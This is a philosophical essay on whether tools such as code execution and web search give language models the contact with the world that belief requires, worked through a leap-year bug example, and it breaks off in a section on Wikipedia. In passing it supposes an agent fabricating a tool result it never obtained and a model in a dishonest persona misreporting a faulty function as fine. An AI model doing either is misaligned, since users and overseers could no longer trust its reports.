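# Do tools give language models the contact with the world that belief requires?

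## What a text-only model lacks and what tools add

On the account most philosophers start from, to believe something is to take a proposition to be true, such as that it is raining. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a technical paper on finding out what AI systems know, starts from this definition and adds that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. Much of the controversy concerns large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A model that receives only text can describe rain well but cannot check whether it is raining. Developers have since connected these models to tools, so that a model's output can run a program, search the web or edit a file, and the result comes back to the model.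 Does that supply the contact with the world that belief requires, if belief requires any?

Unlike a text-only model, a rat has no language, but it acts on the world and changes course when things turn out differently. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats this as evidence that the animals form a map of the place. If a rat has a map, it is hard to avoid saying that it believes the food is in the far corner, since that belief, together with hunger, predicts the new route. The philosopher Donald Davidson, however, questioned in 1982 whether a creature without language can have beliefs at all. A text-only model has language but does not act on the world. If action is what persuades us that the rat has beliefs,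 the lack of it ought to count against the model having them, and tools look like a possible remedy.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) made an influential case against the text-only model. He argued that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world, in the fullest sense of the word, unless its holder can update beliefs in the light of evidence from that world. A person who says that Burundi lies south of Rwanda can, if doubted, look at a map, ask a colleague or think it over. A simple question-answering system built on a language model gives the same answer but can do none of these things.

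A text-only model still has some link to the world. People who had been to Burundi, or had seen its border on a map, wrote some of the sentences in the training data, so facts about Burundi helped shape the network. Shanahan allows for this in a footnote, but says the link holds only "indirectly and parasitically" through the humans who wrote the text. If "world contact" means any causal link through which outside facts affect a system's states, or its outputs affect those facts, then a text-only model has some. It lacks contact that continues after training ends and contact that its own output can bring about.

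### The model, the scaffold and one tool call

The bare model, meaning the trained network alone, is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", for example, "Neil" gets a high probability. To produce a whole reply, other software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the sequence and calls the function again. In a chat application, that software also keeps the transcript and feeds it back in at every turn, because the network retains nothing from one call to the next. This report calls that software the scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues call it a "harness" and define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. Here, an agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it act over several steps, and using the word doesn't assume that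 the system has a mind.

Tools need only a modest extension of the scaffold. An invented example shows how they work. Somebody gives an agent a small program containing a function that checks dates, and asks whether the function wrongly accepts 29 February 2100. No such date exists. A year that 100 divides is a leap year only if 400 divides it too, so 2000 had a 29 February and 2100 will not. Suppose the programmer wrote the leap-year test like this:

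```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The test is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, which is a good way for a bug to survive.

The scaffold first places a list of tools in the model's input, with each tool's name, description and arguments. The model then generates tokens as usual, but its training has made it likely to produce a tool call at a suitable point. The call is only text, in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a request to run the date check on 2100, 2, 29. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the function on a real computer, appends the returned value, `True`, to the transcript as a tool result, and calls the model again on the longer transcript. What the model generates next depends on a sequence that contains `True`. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out this loop in eight lines of code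 that call the model, run any tools the reply requests, append the results, and repeat until a reply contains no request.

Lambert's own examples illustrate what tools add. A model whose training ended before the last election may well name the wrong president, which a single search would correct. To find the fiftieth Fibonacci number, a model with tools can run a short program and copy out the answer, 12,586,269,025, instead of recalling or guessing the digits. Without tools, a model cannot even begin to sort the papers in your downloads folder into another directory.

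In the date example, the agent opens the project's README, the file that describes the software, where the author says the program handles leap years. It searches the web and finds a page with the calendar rule. It runs the function and gets `True`, which confirms the bug. It then adds the rule about centuries to the leap-year test, runs the function again and gets `False`.

A text-only model could have supplied the calendar rule, since countless pages contain it, but no page records what this particular function returns for 29 February 2100. If the user had pasted the code into the conversation, a text-only model might have worked out the answer by reading it, as a programmer can, but it would have had no way to find out if it had misread the code. The edit adds influence from the model to the world, because the tokens the model generated changed how the function behaves.

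### Two loops

All of that happens within one session, and the network that generates the agent's last sentence is number for number the network that generated its first. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, have stayed where they were. Only the input has grown. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $c_t$ for the transcript at step $t$, $a_t$ for what the model generates and $o_t$ for the tool result. Then

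$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + o_t,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over outputs and the plus sign means "append". The transcript $c$ carries a time index and $\theta$ does not. This is the run-time loop: action, result, next action, with the weights fixed. Delete the transcript and the `True` has gone, unless the scaffold saved a note of it somewhere.

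Developers also use sessions of this kind to train models, and then the results do reach the weights. In the set-up that Lambert describes, the agent alternates actions and tool results through a whole attempt at a task. A grader then gives the completed attempt one reward $r$ (for a coding task, perhaps 1 if the program now passes its tests and 0 if it does not). The algorithm changes $\theta$ so that the actions in well-rewarded attempts become more probable. In the simplest textbook version the change is proportional to

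$$r \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t).$$

The sum in the training loop covers the model's actions but not the tool results. Lambert explains that developers deliberately mask the tool's output so that the model does not learn to predict it. A thousand sessions of repairing date functions would therefore make the network more likely to run a date check before answering, if checking tends to earn reward, but would not train it to produce the word `True` after the check. The network mostly learns procedures from this contact with the world.

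Much commentary on agents that "learn from feedback" doesn't distinguish feedback that enters a model's input from feedback that changes its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that use feedback from the world to adapt how they act, which covers both, but elsewhere in the book they distinguish the two. They write that feedback from tools reaches the model mostly as text in its input, and affects the weights only if developers use the recorded sessions for further training. They also know of no test of whether acting in this way changes the network's representations of meaning. So if a belief must be a lasting state of the network, tools provide much less of what belief requires than the phrase "contact with the world" suggests, at least for an agent whose weights are fixed.

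### Shanahan's ladder

Some readers took Shanahan's 2022 paper to mean that a language model only predicts the next token and so could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects that reading and describes a series of systems for which the word "belief" needs progressively fewer caveats. The first is the bare model, which is wholly passive. He is willing to speak of the knowledge it encodes but finds talk of its beliefs misleading. The second is the chat system, which is less passive because it takes turns in a conversation. He thinks it natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a particular paper, because this helps make sense of what comes next. He would still not use "belief" in its full sense, even for a chat system that converses as well as a person. Next come models that accept images as well as text, then systems that can act in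 more ways, such as retrieving web pages or running Python code. The last are systems that control a robot, or an avatar in a three-dimensional game world, and receive its camera's view.

Shanahan's reason comes from a domestic example. Somebody asks whether the pot over there is full of water, and another person walks across, looks in and reports back. A simple chat system can't do anything like this. Shanahan holds that the word "belief" originally belongs to scenes like this one, in which people engage with the world, find something out and adjust what they do and say. Each rung brings a system closer to taking part in such scenes.

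He intends this as a claim about how the word "belief" is used. He explains that when he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, this is shorthand for saying that the word is not always appropriate to what a model outputs, even where it would be appropriate to a person who said the same thing. He follows the later Wittgenstein, who examined how people use words and distrusted theories about what the words must stand for. The ladder therefore shows how odd it would be to say that a date-checking agent has a belief about the function, and this oddness comes in degrees. If you suppose that there is a fact of the matter about whether the agent has that belief, you can't use the ladder to find it out.

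Even as a guide to usage, the ladder is a little rough. It puts web pages and Python on the same rung, although fetching what somebody once wrote and running a function are quite different ways of finding something out. In 2022 Shanahan had considered a system that consults Wikipedia, and remained wary of it. The ladder is also in tension with what the earlier paper says about robots. That paper discusses SayCan, a system in which a language model proposes household actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which are feasible. Shanahan concluded that we should be just as cautious in describing embodied systems as disembodied ones, partly because SayCan's language model had learned its words from text alone and had never talked with other speakers in a shared setting. Adding a camera or a Python interpreter afterwards doesn't change how a model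 learned its language, so it doesn't address this worry. The 2024 note drops the worry, or at least gives it much less weight.

The date example has most of the structure of the pot scene. Somebody asks a question, the agent checks, and what it writes afterwards depends on what it found. But the agent doesn't walk anywhere or look at anything. Whether that matters depends on what a belief is, which the ladder doesn't settle.

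### Accounts of belief and the verdicts they can give

Philosophers who offer an account of belief disagree about where to look for it. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs that figure in the best rational explanation of its behaviour as a whole. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating a thing as if it were a rational agent and seeing whether its behaviour then makes sense.

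Causal accounts hold that a system's internal state is about whatever it stands in the right causal relation to. A state could be about the water in a pot, for example, only if such water influences it in the right way. Function-based accounts, also called teleosemantics, belong to the same family but appeal to selection. They hold that a state is about what evolution or some other process selected it to carry information about.

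Action-based accounts tie belief to the pursuit of goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on AI systems, quotes Robert Stalnaker's formulation, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. On such a view, a system that has neither desires nor anything that plays their role has no beliefs, however fluent its output.

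*AI Wellbeing* surveys theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have beliefs. Even if that is correct, it doesn't settle whether tools make a difference, because an agent that has beliefs with tools might also have them without tools. Tools change the verdict only on accounts where a model without them lacks beliefs because it lacks contact with the world. On other accounts, the model already has beliefs without tools, or lacks them for some other reason.

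- Yes already. The text-only model met the conditions, and tools at most give observers more behaviour to judge by. This is easy to miss, since watching an agent run a check makes talk of belief far more tempting, and better evidence for a belief can look like the arrival of one.
- Yes now. The account demands contact of a kind that the text-only model lacked, and tools supply it.
- Still no. Either tools supply the wrong kind of contact, or the account demands something else as well, such as goals of the agent's own, which a Python interpreter does not provide.

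After the agent first runs the date function, the transcript contains `True` and the model generates the sentence "The function wrongly accepts 29 February 2100." On a "yes already" verdict, the same network could have believed this after only reading the code. On a "yes now" verdict, the run made the belief possible. On a "still no" verdict, nothing in the system believes the sentence, even though it is true and the agent produced it by a reliable method.

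## Settling which thing would hold the belief

When the date-checking agent produces the sentence "The function wrongly accepts 29 February 2100", at least four things could hold that belief. To see how they differ, suppose that after the first run the agent adds the line "date check accepts 29 Feb 2100, century rule missing" to a notes file, and somebody closes the session before the repair.

The run didn't change the weights, but it did change the session, whose input now contains the result. The belief could also belong to the character the model plays, the helpful assistant that the "I" in "I ran the check" seems to refer to. Another candidate is the whole system of weights, scaffold and files, which still has the note the next morning, when a new session can read it into its input.

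The choice makes a practical difference when two sessions run at once. Suppose a colleague starts another session on the same weights, and its agent opens only the README, where the programmer claims that the program handles leap years. The agent reports that the function is fine. If the weights hold beliefs, a single believer thinks the function is both right and wrong. If sessions hold them, there are two believers who disagree. If the whole system holds them, the number of believers depends on whether the two sessions share a notes file.

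Philosophers call the question of what would hold the belief the "individuation problem". In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe it as the problem of determining which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They add that it arises even for people who treat talk of a model's mental states as a useful fiction, since a fictional belief must still be attributed to something.

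### Beliefs as sentences in a file

The most direct argument that agents have beliefs locates those beliefs in the agents' files. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a text description of its job, relationships and goals. Software records what the agent observes, in ordinary English, in a file called the memory stream. The language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, and all of this is added to the file. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do at the party, and their answers shaped it.

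Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence with that content. They check the proposal against representationalism, probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, which holds that a belief is an internal representation with the right content and the right causal powers. Jerry Fodor's version requires that these representations can be true or false, that they cause things, and that the rough generalisations of everyday psychology mostly hold of them (for example, that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want). The sentences in a memory stream seem to meet all three conditions. Fodor had to posit a hidden language of thought in the brain, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents it is English.

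The note about 29 February looks like a belief by this standard. It is true until somebody repairs the function, and it can change what tomorrow's session does. But the README on the same computer has a sentence about leap years that also has content and changes what an agent does after opening the file, and nobody would say that the agent believes the README merely because the file is there. So having content and causing behaviour isn't enough. The system also has to use the sentence as something settled, rather than as a claim that somebody made. The Smallville software arranges this by feeding the stored sentences to the model as the agent's own memories. A coding agent with an ordinary folder of files may have no such arrangement, and then whether a note counts as a belief depends on what the model does with it each time.

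On this account, the system together with its files holds the belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model inside it to a cerebral cortex, and doubt that a model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

### The puppet test

If stored sentences and a mechanism that acts on them were sufficient for belief, even fictional characters would seem to have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who fixes the beliefs and desires of every character and then works out, step by step, what each of them would do. The characters' states seem to play the same roles as the agent's. To avoid attributing beliefs to the characters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that only real things have beliefs. They explain "real" by contrast with a marionette, which might behave in a very complicated way, but the explanation of each thing it does involves the puppeteer's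 mental states about that very thing.

Under this condition, the Reality Requirement, a thing has no beliefs of its own if other people's mental states about its behaviour explain everything it does. The novelist's characters fail the requirement, and so does Microsoft, on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers, and the lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing explain the filing.

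The date-checking agent seems to pass. The person who asked about 2100 expected it to look into the question, but may have had no belief about whether it would call the function or open the README first. The developers who rewarded checking during training had no view about this particular check. The case is less clear if the user dictates every step, for example by telling the agent to run the function on three given numbers and paste in the result. The user's beliefs about what the agent will do then explain nearly all of its behaviour, although nobody decided in advance which value it would report.

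Approval is a harder case because many coding tools make the user confirm each command before the scaffold runs it, so each action depends on a person's belief about it, as the lawsuit depends on the lawyer's. I think the best reply on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's behalf is that the user's approval explains why a command ran, while the transcript and the weights explain why it was that command. Microsoft, by contrast, has no comparable source of proposals outside the minds of its staff.

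Passing the test doesn't show much by itself. A thermostat passes, since nobody has a belief about each of its clicks. The test rules out puppets, but the case for belief has to be made on other grounds.

### Otto's notebook

People also keep information outside their heads, and in 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" that some of it counts as belief. Sean Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, applies their best-known case to language models. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has a very poor memory, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked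 it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it. On their view, information counts as belief because of the role it plays, whether it is stored inside or outside the body.

Clark and Chalmers count the information in Otto's notebook as belief because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them without further thought. Writing that is merely within reach does not qualify. They also considered requiring that he had consciously endorsed the information earlier, but were less sure of this.

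Whether the agent's note qualifies depends on the scaffold. Some scaffolds load a notes file into the input at the start of every session, which makes the note about as available as Otto's notebook. Others leave the agent to decide whether to search a folder that may hold hundreds of files. If the agent never reopens the file that mentions 2100, Clark and Chalmers's own conditions exclude the note. An agent that opens the file in six sessions out of ten falls between these cases. Trott observes that ordinary memory is also unreliable, so an occasional miss can't disqualify the note, but the conditions don't specify how many misses would.

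The trust condition raises a different difficulty. Somebody may have repaired the function overnight, so a careful agent should run the check again instead of relying on yesterday's note. The better an agent is at rechecking, the less its notes resemble Otto's notebook, because they work more like reminders of things to look into.

Trott's larger question is where the system ends, such as whether all of Python is part of an agent that can run it. He prefers to ask which components take part in a given operation, and would count the model, its calls and at least the web pages it opened. In the date example, this would put the faulty function inside the system that answers the question. `True` would then come from within the believer, and running the check would be more like remembering than observing. That is awkward for anyone who thinks tools supply world contact, because a system can't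 make contact with something by including it. The notebook conditions give a reason to leave the function outside, since the agent consulted it to settle an open question, whereas Otto's notebook holds answers he has already accepted.

### The objection that nothing stays the same for long

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that the memories belong to a single agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, dispute this. They set four preconditions for calling something an agent. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings, and the agent must remain the same during a run, remain the same across separate runs, and not contradict itself in what it does and how we describe it. They argue that agents built on language models struggle to meet all four because the network keeps no record between calls, its outputs vary by chance, small changes of wording can produce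 very different replies, and it receives everything as tokens.

Written memories don't help either, in their view, since memory is "just another form of context". When two agents run on one network with partly overlapping memory stores, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. The colleague's session is an example of this. If it has access to the notes file but hasn't opened it, the system reports that the function is fine while its memory contains a record that it isn't.

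Part of this argument proves less than Perrier and Bennett want. Otto's notebook also works only when he reads it, so having to enter the input is not a special defect of an agent's memory. A belief also need not last long. People believe for a minute that they left the kettle on, then check and drop the idea. Perrier and Bennett distinguish staying the same during a run from staying the same across runs, and a believer that exists for one session only needs to stay the same during that session. The date agent can have a belief about the function at eleven o'clock even if nothing with that belief exists at noon.

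This reply doesn't remove the demand for consistency. If rewording the question halfway through the session flipped the answer about 2100, it would be hard to credit the session with a belief even for a minute. The answer should be steadier with `True` in the transcript than when the model has to produce it from its weights alone, but that is a guess that needs to be tested. Perrier and Bennett call for such measurements but don't report any of their own.

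### What counts as one session

Anyone who says the session holds the belief has to say what a session is. Chalmers approaches this question using "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. The concept lets Chalmers ask which thing we are talking to without first settling whether it really believes anything.

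Chalmers rejects the model itself because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. He also rejects the hardware, because one server may handle the opening message in New York and another the follow-up in Texas, while a single chip serves many users at the same time. The next candidate is a "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But providers sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length, and the conversation carries on. Chalmers therefore picks the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before. In the abstract for a Simons Foundation seminar with the same title as his 2025 paper, *What We Talk to When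 We Talk to Language Models*, he calls the things we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, so they count a new mind when the model changes. Their reason is that a network stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and later steps look these up through a mechanism called attention. In one study they describe, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it generated "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." An internal feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the new line. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the stored results, so it might end the line with "habit" instead.

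Beckmann and Butlin use the same evidence against Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that these are not enough for a lasting mind. They are right that the stored states are much richer than the words. But the weights and the transcript together determine those states almost completely. Beckmann and Butlin rely on this themselves when a conversation moves to another server, where the same model usually rebuilds nearly identical states from the text. So Birch is right about what connects the steps, and the dispute is over whether the states that the weights produce from the transcript amount to a lasting mind.

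The choice between Chalmers's view and Beckmann and Butlin's hardly matters for the date check. The transcript contains `True`, so a replacement model would probably arrive at much the same state. Tool results survive a change of model better than any other part of a session because they are text, whereas a half-formed plan that the model had not yet put into words could be lost.

Congdon imagines an extreme case in which two models alternate, each producing one token of a reply. He hasn't tried it, but he expects the reply would still make sense. Chalmers can call this one thread, while Beckmann and Butlin's view seems to imply two minds taking turns within a sentence. Congdon concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist token by token, which would mean nothing lasts long enough to believe anything about a function.

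### The character as believer

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, by which they mean a stable and recognisable profile of dispositions with broadly coherent beliefs and values. On one version of this idea, a mind lasts as long as a single persona stays active in a session. On the other, every session in which the same model plays the same persona belongs to one mind.

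Some evidence suggests that personas are more than loose descriptions. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and found that the main difference among the resulting internal states ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher, to roles like ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming consciousness, and edited only the stored states for its own earlier replies, shifting them about 15 per cent along this scale. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The experiment was small, used one model and is preliminary by their own account, but it does show that past states can carry a character forward.

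Their other experiment casts more doubt on whether the character holds beliefs about tool results. While the model processed the user's messages, its position on the assistant scale was almost the same whether or not the experimenters had held its replies to the assistant character. The persona seems to be active only when the model generates text. A tool result is also input, so if the model processes it the same way, which they did not test, no character is active when `True` comes in. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that the persona persists throughout, because the model is poised to return to it.

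It also matters how much playing a character changes a model's internal representations. Congdon objects that if you tell a model to play a villain, its apparent beliefs invert at once, so they are not much like beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) in which models that convincingly played historical figures kept largely the same internal representations of what is true. Training that shifted the model's whole persona changed those representations more broadly. An agent told to play a dishonest contractor might therefore write that the function is fine while the model still represents it as faulty, in which case the belief, if there is one, would not be the contractor's.

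The puppet test has the strange consequence that the weaker the case for a mind in the model, the more likely the assistant is to pass. If the model has mental states about what the assistant would write next, the assistant is like the novelist's character and has no beliefs of its own. If the model has no mental states, the assistant passes because nobody's beliefs explain its behaviour. *Fictionalism about Personas* avoids this puzzle by treating personas as fictional characters that the model generates. It argues against the claim that the model really has the persona's mental states, mainly on the grounds that this claim can't explain how training would produce them.

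### What each choice commits the judge to

If the weights are the believer, only training can give the believer a new belief, so what the agent discovers about 2100 during a run is irrelevant to the verdict. Treating the weights as the believer is reasonable for the calendar rule, which every session draws on. But concluding that the function is wrong requires both the rule and the result, and the result is never in the weights.

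A session consists of the weights running on a transcript, so it has both. Anyone who treats the session as the believer must accept that believers come into existence in enormous numbers and last for minutes or hours, and must say whether a believer ends when the model changes. On this view, tool results can affect belief as soon as they arrive.

Someone who says the character holds the belief has to show that characters have boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin think one persona can't span many sessions without such boundaries, and describe the evidence for them as partial. Someone who chooses the character must also accept that the same assistant can believe the function is right in one session and wrong in another. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times.

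The whole system is the only candidate that could go on believing something about the function overnight, when no session is running. Anyone with access to the disk could also change its beliefs. If someone deleted the line about 29 February in a text editor, the system would lose a belief without any part of it having reconsidered the matter.

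## Tracing where a tool's answer comes from

Whichever of these candidates holds the belief, a tool result can help only if it brings in something the candidate didn't already have. The objection that tools never do this, because they only give an agent more to read, is right about some tools but not others. People wrote the web pages a search returns and the README the agent opens, just as they wrote the text the model learned from. The way to tell whether the objection applies to a tool is to trace the tool's answer back to the fact in question and ask whether the answer would have been different if the fact had been different.

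Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls an output "answerable" to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. Answerability is derivative when it comes from corrections that people made before training ended. For example, cartographers corrected their maps of central Africa, later writers relied on those maps, and a model that learned from the writers gets the border right. Answerability is live when a new mismatch can still affect the current output. Training text never supplies the live kind, and it doesn't always supply the derivative kind. A model trained on a mass of propaganda learns from text about the world that people corrected to fit the party line rather than the facts.

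Some tool results are relayed text, which a person wrote earlier. Others are produced results, which nobody wrote and come from something that happens when the tool runs. The objection assumes that every tool result is relayed text, and that relayed text is a poor kind of contact with the world.

### From the fact to the tokens

Suppose the date agent searches the web for the calendar rule. Somebody who knew the rule wrote it on a page, a search engine copied the page into its index, and the search tool put a passage from it in the transcript. If the rule had been different, the page would have been different too, since many people use calendars and would notice a mistake. Unlike a text-only model, the agent can also read a correction to the page later the same day. But the agent is still in contact with a record, and the page's author made that record match the fact.

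Reynolds lists ways such a search can go wrong while appearing to work. The index may be out of date, the tool may match a question's wording but miss its substance, or it may split a page into passages at a bad place. The leap-year rule is unusually vulnerable to bad splits. If a passage ended after "every year divisible by 4 is a leap year" and the exception for centuries fell in the next passage, the first passage would give the agent the programmer's mistake even though the page is correct.

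Reading the README is worse, because its sentence about leap years would have been there with or without the bug. The programmer wrote both the function and that sentence thinking that checking divisibility by 4 was enough.

People also wrote the source file, but the line `return year % 4 == 0` is the text the computer follows when it runs the function, not a report about the function. If the function were different, the agent would have read a different line. Likewise, an agent that opens a contract to see whether it has a break clause is checking the fact directly, although people wrote every word of the contract. Human authorship is therefore a concern only when what the text says about a fact depends on the author's opinion of it.

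The computer produced the `True` for 29 February 2100 by loading the function, dividing 2100 by 4, finding no remainder and returning a value, which the scaffold turned into text. After the agent added the century rule, the same call returned `False`. People wrote the programming language and the function, but the result was not text relayed from them, just as a thermometer's makers did not write down today's temperature.

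The position paper *Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a related but slightly different distinction. It separates reasoning, which recombines information the agent already has in its weights and transcript, from external tool use, which brings in new information or changes the environment. The date check is hard to classify this way. Once the agent has read the source, its transcript contains everything a perfect reasoner would need, so running the check adds information only for a model that might have misread the line.

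Running a program gives a model evidence about the state of a computer, and about whatever the program describes only if something else connects the two. If a leap-year function returns `True` for 2100, that is excellent evidence about what the function does but useless as evidence about the calendar. An agent that relied on it to answer "will there be a 29 February in 2100?" would be wrong, even though the computer had executed the program perfectly. Similarly, a query to a stock database shows what somebody entered, which may not match what is on the shelves.

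*From Perception to Action* (2026), a paper on agents that work with physical space, separates "symbolic" tools, such as code execution and database queries, from physical actions such as grasping. It describes the tools' outcomes as deterministic and the physical actions as uncertain and irreversible. This distinction is a little too neat, since an agent can irreversibly delete the only copy of a file, and the same search can return different pages on different days. A computer is also part of the world, and a question about a piece of software is a question about the computer's state.

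A program would need a sensor to find out about the pot of water in Shanahan's example. The water moves a float, the float changes a voltage, and the voltage becomes a number in the transcript. Reynolds compares different ways of producing the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If a calibrated instrument produced the figure, a different amount of lead would have given a different figure. If a text-only model produced it because such figures are typical of laboratory reports, the amount of lead made no difference, even if the sentence happens to be true. A figure that the agent copies from yesterday's database is in between, because it depends on the sample as it was yesterday but not on any changes since.

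A person's reply can belong at either end, depending on what the person does before answering. If the programmer replies from memory that the function handles leap years, the agent is in the same position as when it read the README. If the programmer runs the function first, the reply is relayed text that carries a produced result, and it would have been different if the function had been different. Reynolds discusses the philosopher Jessica Pepp's suggestion that language models may come into contact with objects through whatever shaped their users' messages. Reynolds answers that somebody else did the perceiving, and that the model gets no feedback from the exchange when the user was wrong. This seems right about a message that simply arrives, but it is less convincing when the agent can write back and ask the programmer to try the year 2000 as well, because the agent's output then influences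 what the programmer looks at.

Sensitivity to a fact isn't yet the ability to put a mistake right. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that correctly raises an alert whenever the readings drift, while everybody ignores the alerts. What is missing there is "corrective control", which has five conditions:

- Changes in the fact must reach the system.
- The system must be able to register a mismatch against some standard.
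- The check must not simply repeat the error it is checking for.
- The mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response.
- The response must be able to improve the output in time.

The date agent meets all five for its one question. Changing the function changes the value it returns, and the calendar rule is the standard for whether that value is correct. The computer doesn't share the model's misreadings. A wrong answer for a specific date points to the leap-year test, which the agent then fixes. The experiments discussed later address how reliably real models act on results like this.

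### Some numbers for 29 February 2100

Invented figures show how far apart the README and the run are as evidence. Let $F$ be the claim that the function is faulty, meaning that it accepts 29 February 2100, and let $e$ be a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid e)}{P(\neg F \mid e)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)} \times \frac{P(e \mid F)}{P(e \mid \neg F)}.$$

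The last fraction expresses numerically whether the answer would have differed. If $e$ is just as likely with a sound function as with a faulty one, the fraction is 1 and $e$ changes nothing.

Start with a 10% chance that the function is faulty. Programmers who get leap years wrong usually think they have got them right, so suppose the README claims that the program handles leap years 90% of the time when the function is faulty and 95% of the time when it isn't. Then

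$$P(F \mid \text{README}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.090}{0.945} \approx 0.095.$$

Reading the README has moved the chance from 10% to about 9.5%, which is slightly in the wrong direction and hardly at all.

Next, the agent runs the function, which accepts the date. Suppose this happens 99% of the time if the function is faulty and 1% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because the agent has loaded an old copy of the file by mistake. The run doesn't depend on the README, so the two pieces of evidence can be combined directly:

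$$P(F \mid \text{README}, \texttt{True}) = \frac{0.095 \times 0.99}{0.095 \times 0.99 + 0.905 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91.$$

One word of output has taken the chance from about 9.5% to about 91%.

Suppose the tool never ran the function. Programmers often swap in a dummy that returns a fixed value during testing, and a badly built scaffold might return a cached value from another program. Either way, the result would have been `True` whether or not this function was faulty, so the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 9.5%. The same is true if the model makes up a result without calling the tool. (If it read the code first, the result is as strong as the evidence from that reading.) A cached value from an earlier run of this function is better, because it is evidence about the function as it was then and goes out of date only if someone edits the file.

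The transcript looks the same in all these cases, so an agent usually can't be certain which one it is in. The table uses the same figures but adds some probability that the value is canned, meaning it would have been `True` regardless.

| Chance that the value is canned | Chance of `True` if faulty | Chance of `True` if sound | Chance that the function is faulty, given `True` |
|---|---|---|---|
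| 0% | 99% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 10.9% | 49% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 50.5% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |

A 10% chance that the tool didn't really run is enough to lower the 91% confidence that the function is faulty to about 50%. A faulty function was unlikely to begin with, and a canned `True` is now about as likely an explanation. Repeating the call doesn't help much, because if the first run loaded an old copy of the file or returned a canned value, the second will too. Likewise, ten web pages that copied the calendar rule from one another are little better evidence than one. Calling the function on 28 February 2100 and 30 February 2100 as well would help, since a tool that accepts 30 February is plainly broken or fake.

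These are the chances that someone who understood the tools should assign. They measure how good the evidence is, and a system can receive evidence this good without believing anything, as a smoke alarm does.

### Whether Wikipedia supplies a standard of truth

In 2022 Shanahan considered a system at the weaker end of this range, one that looks things up. He had argued that a bare model has no access to any external reality to check its words against. Wikipedia or another trustworthy site might provide that check. He imagined a system that regularly consults such sources and keeps its predictions accurate through model editing, a technique for changing particular facts stored in a network's weights. This looks much like updating beliefs in the light of evidence.

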